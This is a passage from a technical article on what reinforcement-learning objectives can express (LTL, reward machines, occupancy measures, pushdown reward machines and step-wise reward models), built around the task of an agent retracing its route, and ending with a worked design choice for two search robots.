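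- For the task of staying in a good state for ever, an LTL formula gives a value of 1 if the chance α of leaving at each step is 0, and a value of 0 for every α above 0. A discounted reward machine cannot produce this jump, because a tiny α hardly affects the steps that matter.
- Suppose there is one state with three actions, and the designer wants to rank "always the first" above "always the second" above "always the third". Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 do this. An LTL formula is either true or false of each of the three runs, so it can separate them into only two groups.

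The restriction to stationary policies matters even more for retracing. In the corridor, such a policy is just the probability p of going from a to t. Its chance of retracing is (1 − p)/(2 − p) if p is above 0, and 0 if p is 0. Now consider the formula

¬t U (t ∧ X X s)

which requires the agent to reach t and to be at s two steps after first doing so. Its chance of being true is 1 − p if p is above 0, and 0 if p is 0. Both chances fall steadily as p rises towards 1, and both are 0 at the two ends. The formula therefore ranks all stationary policies in the corridor exactly as the retracing requirement does. By the definition above, LTL can express this ranking, although no LTL formula is equivalent to the requirement.

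The formula and the requirement no longer agree once the agent has memory. An agent that makes two laps out and only one lap back satisfies the formula but breaks the requirement. To rank all policies with memory, an LTL formula would have to accept exactly the correct traces, which the pigeonhole argument rules out.

### What changes when policies have memory?

In an appendix, Subramani and colleagues consider which of their results still hold for policies with memory. Every negative result does, because a ranking of all policies includes a ranking of the stationary ones. Some positive results fail, including those about occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the agent is expected to make each transition, with later steps discounted. For stationary policies, this list determines the probability of every trajectory, so objectives that depend on it are among the most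 expressive in the comparison. These objectives can no longer express everything that a reward machine can when policies have memory.

The nine-label runs in the corridor give an extreme example. One policy always produces the middle run, s a s a t a s a s, which is correct. Another goes directly to t on its first visit to a with probability

q = γ² / (1 + γ²)

and then completes the first of the three runs. Otherwise, it completes the last. With γ = 0.9, q is about 0.45. The first run makes its step from a to t two steps earlier than the middle run, and the last makes it two steps later. The value of q is chosen so that the discounts balance:

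qγ + (1 − q)γ⁵ = γ³

The same holds for every other transition, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure, although one always retraces its route and the other never does. No Markov reward with this discount factor can distinguish them, and neither can any function of the occupancy measure.

### Scoring whole trajectories

A function that assigns a number to each complete trajectory can express "return the way you came" by giving 1 to a correct return and 0 to everything else. A policy's value is then its average score. Subramani and colleagues show that such functions can express everything that LTL and reward machines can. Their argument for reward machines also covers machines with a stack, since the trajectory determines every state, stack and reward.

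They also prove a surprising equivalence. We get the same expressive power from an ordinary Markov reward if we may apply any function we like to its discounted total before averaging. To see how, take a discount factor of 0.1 and give the four steps in the corridor these rewards:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| s to a | 1 |
| a to s | 2 |
| a to t | 3 |
| t to a | 4 |

The run s a t a s then has a total of 1.342, and the middle nine-label run has 1.2134212. The digits record the whole route, so the function applied afterwards can read them and check the return. This memory is limited by the number's precision. A standard 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, so it would lose part of any longer walk. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on precision that real computers do not have, and they suspect that the most expressive formalisms are impractical to optimise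 in general.

Scores for trajectories still cannot express every objective. A designer might want the agent to succeed at least half the time and not care whether it succeeds more often than that. An average of scores cannot express this, because if success scores more than failure, the average keeps rising with the chance of success. The designer could express it by applying a threshold to the average itself.

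### The reward hypothesis and the size of the state

The reward hypothesis, which Abel and colleagues trace to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Any reward that depends on the past becomes Markov if the state includes everything that has happened so far. So when no Markov reward captures a task, which looks like a counterexample to the hypothesis, a defender can reply that the designer chose too small a state.

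The reply is correct, and reward machines rely on it, but it weakens the hypothesis to the claim that a reward exists for a goal once the state contains whatever the goal depends on. Someone still has to build that state. Abel and colleagues kept the state fixed, for instance as the agent's coordinates, partly because rewards based on the full history become hard to learn as the history grows.

The larger state has a few versions of each cell if the task is to go round in one direction, but infinitely many if the task is to retrace a path exactly with no deadline. The usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires a finite state space, so it doesn't apply to the retracing task.

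### Breadcrumbs

A designer might hope to avoid this by letting the agent leave marks. When the agent first enters a cell, it leaves an arrow pointing to the cell it came from, and after reaching the target, it follows the arrows. Each arrow leads to a cell that the agent discovered earlier, so the agent must eventually arrive at the start. The agent must not replace old arrows. If it did, going from c to d and back to c would leave the two cells pointing at each other, and the agent could walk between them for ever.

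The agent can follow these arrows home without loops, through doorways it has already crossed. Each cell is either blank or has one of four arrows, so a 20×20 grid has a finite number of arrangements, at most 5⁴⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸⁰.

To retrace its path exactly, the agent needs a pile of arrows in each cell. On the way out, every time it enters a cell, it adds an arrow pointing back to the cell it came from. On the way home, it removes the top arrow from the pile in its current cell and follows it. The table shows two laps in the corridor, with the top of each pile on the left.

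| Agent at | Pile at s | Pile at a | Pile at t |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (start) | | | |
| a | | s | |
| s | a | s | |
| a | a | s s | |
| t | a | s s | a |
| a | a | s s | |
| s | a | s | |
| a | | s | |
| s (end) | | | |

The agent passes through s once on its way home while an arrow is still there, so it keeps going. It stops when it reaches s again and finds no arrow.

The reward is now Markov in the agent's cell, the piles and one bit that records whether the agent has reached t. The agent needs only that bit and the top arrow in its cell. Most of the memory is on the ground, which holds one arrow for every outward step. The piles together store the same information as the checker's stack. By the pigeonhole argument, no fixed number of pile arrangements would be enough.

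### Reward models that score single steps

Designers who cannot write a reward by hand often train a reward model, a program that learns to predict people's judgements of an agent's behaviour. These predictions then serve as the agent's rewards. In a well-known example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips. Subramani and colleagues, who cite this example, note that reward models usually take a single transition as input, which assumes that a Markov reward can express the task.

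Typically, a person sees two clips and chooses the better one. The model scores each step and adds up the scores, giving totals R(A) and R(B) for clips A and B. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, then predicts that the person prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

Suppose people watch the three nine-label runs and always prefer the middle one, because it is the only correct return. Without discounting, all three runs have the same total reward, whatever scores the model gives to single steps. The model therefore predicts 50 percent for every comparison, however long we train it.

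Discounting barely helps. If people compare the middle run equally often with each of the others and γ is 0.9, the best-fitting model gives the middle run a 56 percent chance of being preferred to the first run and a 45 percent chance of being preferred to the last. The model gets slightly better at the first comparison by getting the second wrong. More data would not help, because no choice of scores for single steps can rank the middle run above both of the others.

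Researchers still use this design. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people for reasons as well as choices, but its network maps the features of each step to a number and combines the numbers over the clip. *CRED* (2026) assumes that a trajectory's features are a discounted sum of the features of its steps. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) defines its reward on state-action pairs. People could use reasons to explain that a return was wrong, but a model that scores steps separately cannot represent that information.

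### Judging the whole run

A person can't tell from a clip of the journey home alone whether the agent returned the way it came, so the clip has to include the journey out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons between full trajectories instead of short segments, but notes that a judgement of a whole trajectory gives little indication of which steps were responsible for it. Showing people the whole run is also not enough if the reward model still adds up scores for single steps.

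*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) treats the reward as a function of the entire trajectory. People give each episode one of several grades, and the best policy may need memory. The method assumes that every trajectory comes with a known list of features, but for retracing, most of the difficulty is in choosing those features. If they count visits to each cell, the three corridor runs have identical features. If one feature records whether the return was correct, learning is easy, but only because someone has already built a checker for correct returns.

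A neural network that reads the whole run could in principle learn the comparison, but it would have to generalise to routes longer than those people had judged. The networks tested by Delétang and colleagues often failed to generalise to longer strings when the task was to reverse them. Memorising examples wouldn't work either, because the number of possible routes in the ring doubles with every lap.

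*RLAF* (2025) replaces the human judge with a finite automaton that compares stretches of trajectories. The paper proves that the agent learns a nearly optimal policy for an objective that depends on the past, provided that the preferences are consistent, the agent explores enough and the learned reward can represent the objective. Exact retracing would require an automaton with a stack in place of the finite one. Even then, the learned reward could not represent the objective if it depended only on the agent's cell and action.

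We can meet that assumption by giving the reward model the top symbol of the stack as an extra input. Each step home can then be checked against that symbol without the rest of the path, so even a weighted sum of features, as in *CRED*, can penalise wrong turns. The model would need people's choices only to learn how much a wrong turn matters. But the designer must already know that the task needs a stack.

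### When the robot cannot observe its route

More memory does not help if the labels leave out something that the task depends on. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, compare specifications written in three kinds of terms:

- the robot's true states;
- its actions and sensor readings;
- its information states, each of which is the set of states it might be in, given what it has done and sensed.

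They call a task posable in one of these terms if success never depends on information that the term leaves out. In one of their examples, a robot in a corridor of ten cells does not know where it starts. If the robot has no sensor, the task "visit cell 1" is easy to state in terms of true states but impossible to state in terms of actions, because a robot that starts in cell 1 has already succeeded, while one that starts in cell 2 may take the same actions and never reach cell 1.

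Returning home has the same problem. Suppose the cells are numbered from left to right and the robot tries to move right once, then left once. If it starts in cell 9, it goes to cell 10 and comes back. If it starts in cell 10, the wall stops its first move and it finishes in cell 9. The commands are identical in both runs, so no checker that reads only commands can determine whether the robot is home, even with a stack or unlimited memory. A collision sensor would be enough to distinguish them.

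Sakçak and colleagues also show that LTL can express some tasks in terms of actions and sensor readings but not in terms of true states. One example is obtaining a negative reading from a sensor that gives the correct distance to the left wall but with a random sign. The same states can produce either sign, so a formula about states cannot specify the task. The researchers also prove that LTL can express through actions and readings any task it can express through information states. A robot's estimate of its position therefore adds no expressive power to its record of actions and readings, although it may make formulas easier to write.

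A designer should therefore check the labels before choosing a logic. The maze machine that recorded moves into walls had enough memory, but its labels described the moves the agent attempted instead of where it went.

### A worked choice for two robots

Suppose a designer has to train two robots to search damaged buildings. Each building is a 20×20 grid of one-metre cells, with the target in a corner. The designer gives both robots the instruction "come back the way you went".

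The first robot is a scout, and the danger is weak floors. Repeating a detour would not make the robot any safer, so the instruction should mean "use only doorways that you have already crossed". The instruction needs no deadline. If the map is known, the LTL formula for doorways is enough.

If the map is unknown, the designer cannot write that formula in advance. A pushdown reward machine that takes the robot's actual movements as input works in every building. It requires the robot to retrace its path exactly, which is stricter than necessary, but the robot can make this easy by avoiding detours on the way out. If the owner only wants the robot to keep an escape route open, the requirement is about what the robot could do rather than what it does, and neither the formula nor the machine expresses it.

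The second robot lays a cable behind it and must wind it up on the way home by driving back along its whole path, including any stretches it covered more than once. The cable is 38 metres long, so the robot can take at most 38 steps on the way out. Because of this limit, the requirement can be expressed in LTL and by a finite automaton. But on a grid of this size, the formula and the automaton would both be enormous, whereas a pushdown reward machine needs only four states and a stack that holds 38 moves. The designer should therefore choose the pushdown reward machine, even though it is more expressive than the task strictly requires.

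The remaining decision is where to store the route once training is over and the checker is gone. The cable itself can store it. Where the cable crosses itself, the top strand is the one the robot laid last, so the robot must wind it up first. A robot with a camera that can follow the top strand needs only one more bit, to record whether it has reached the target. In a simulator without a cable, the top symbol of the machine's stack can replace the strand. If dust hides the cable, the robot has to store its own route, which takes 76 bits at two bits per move.
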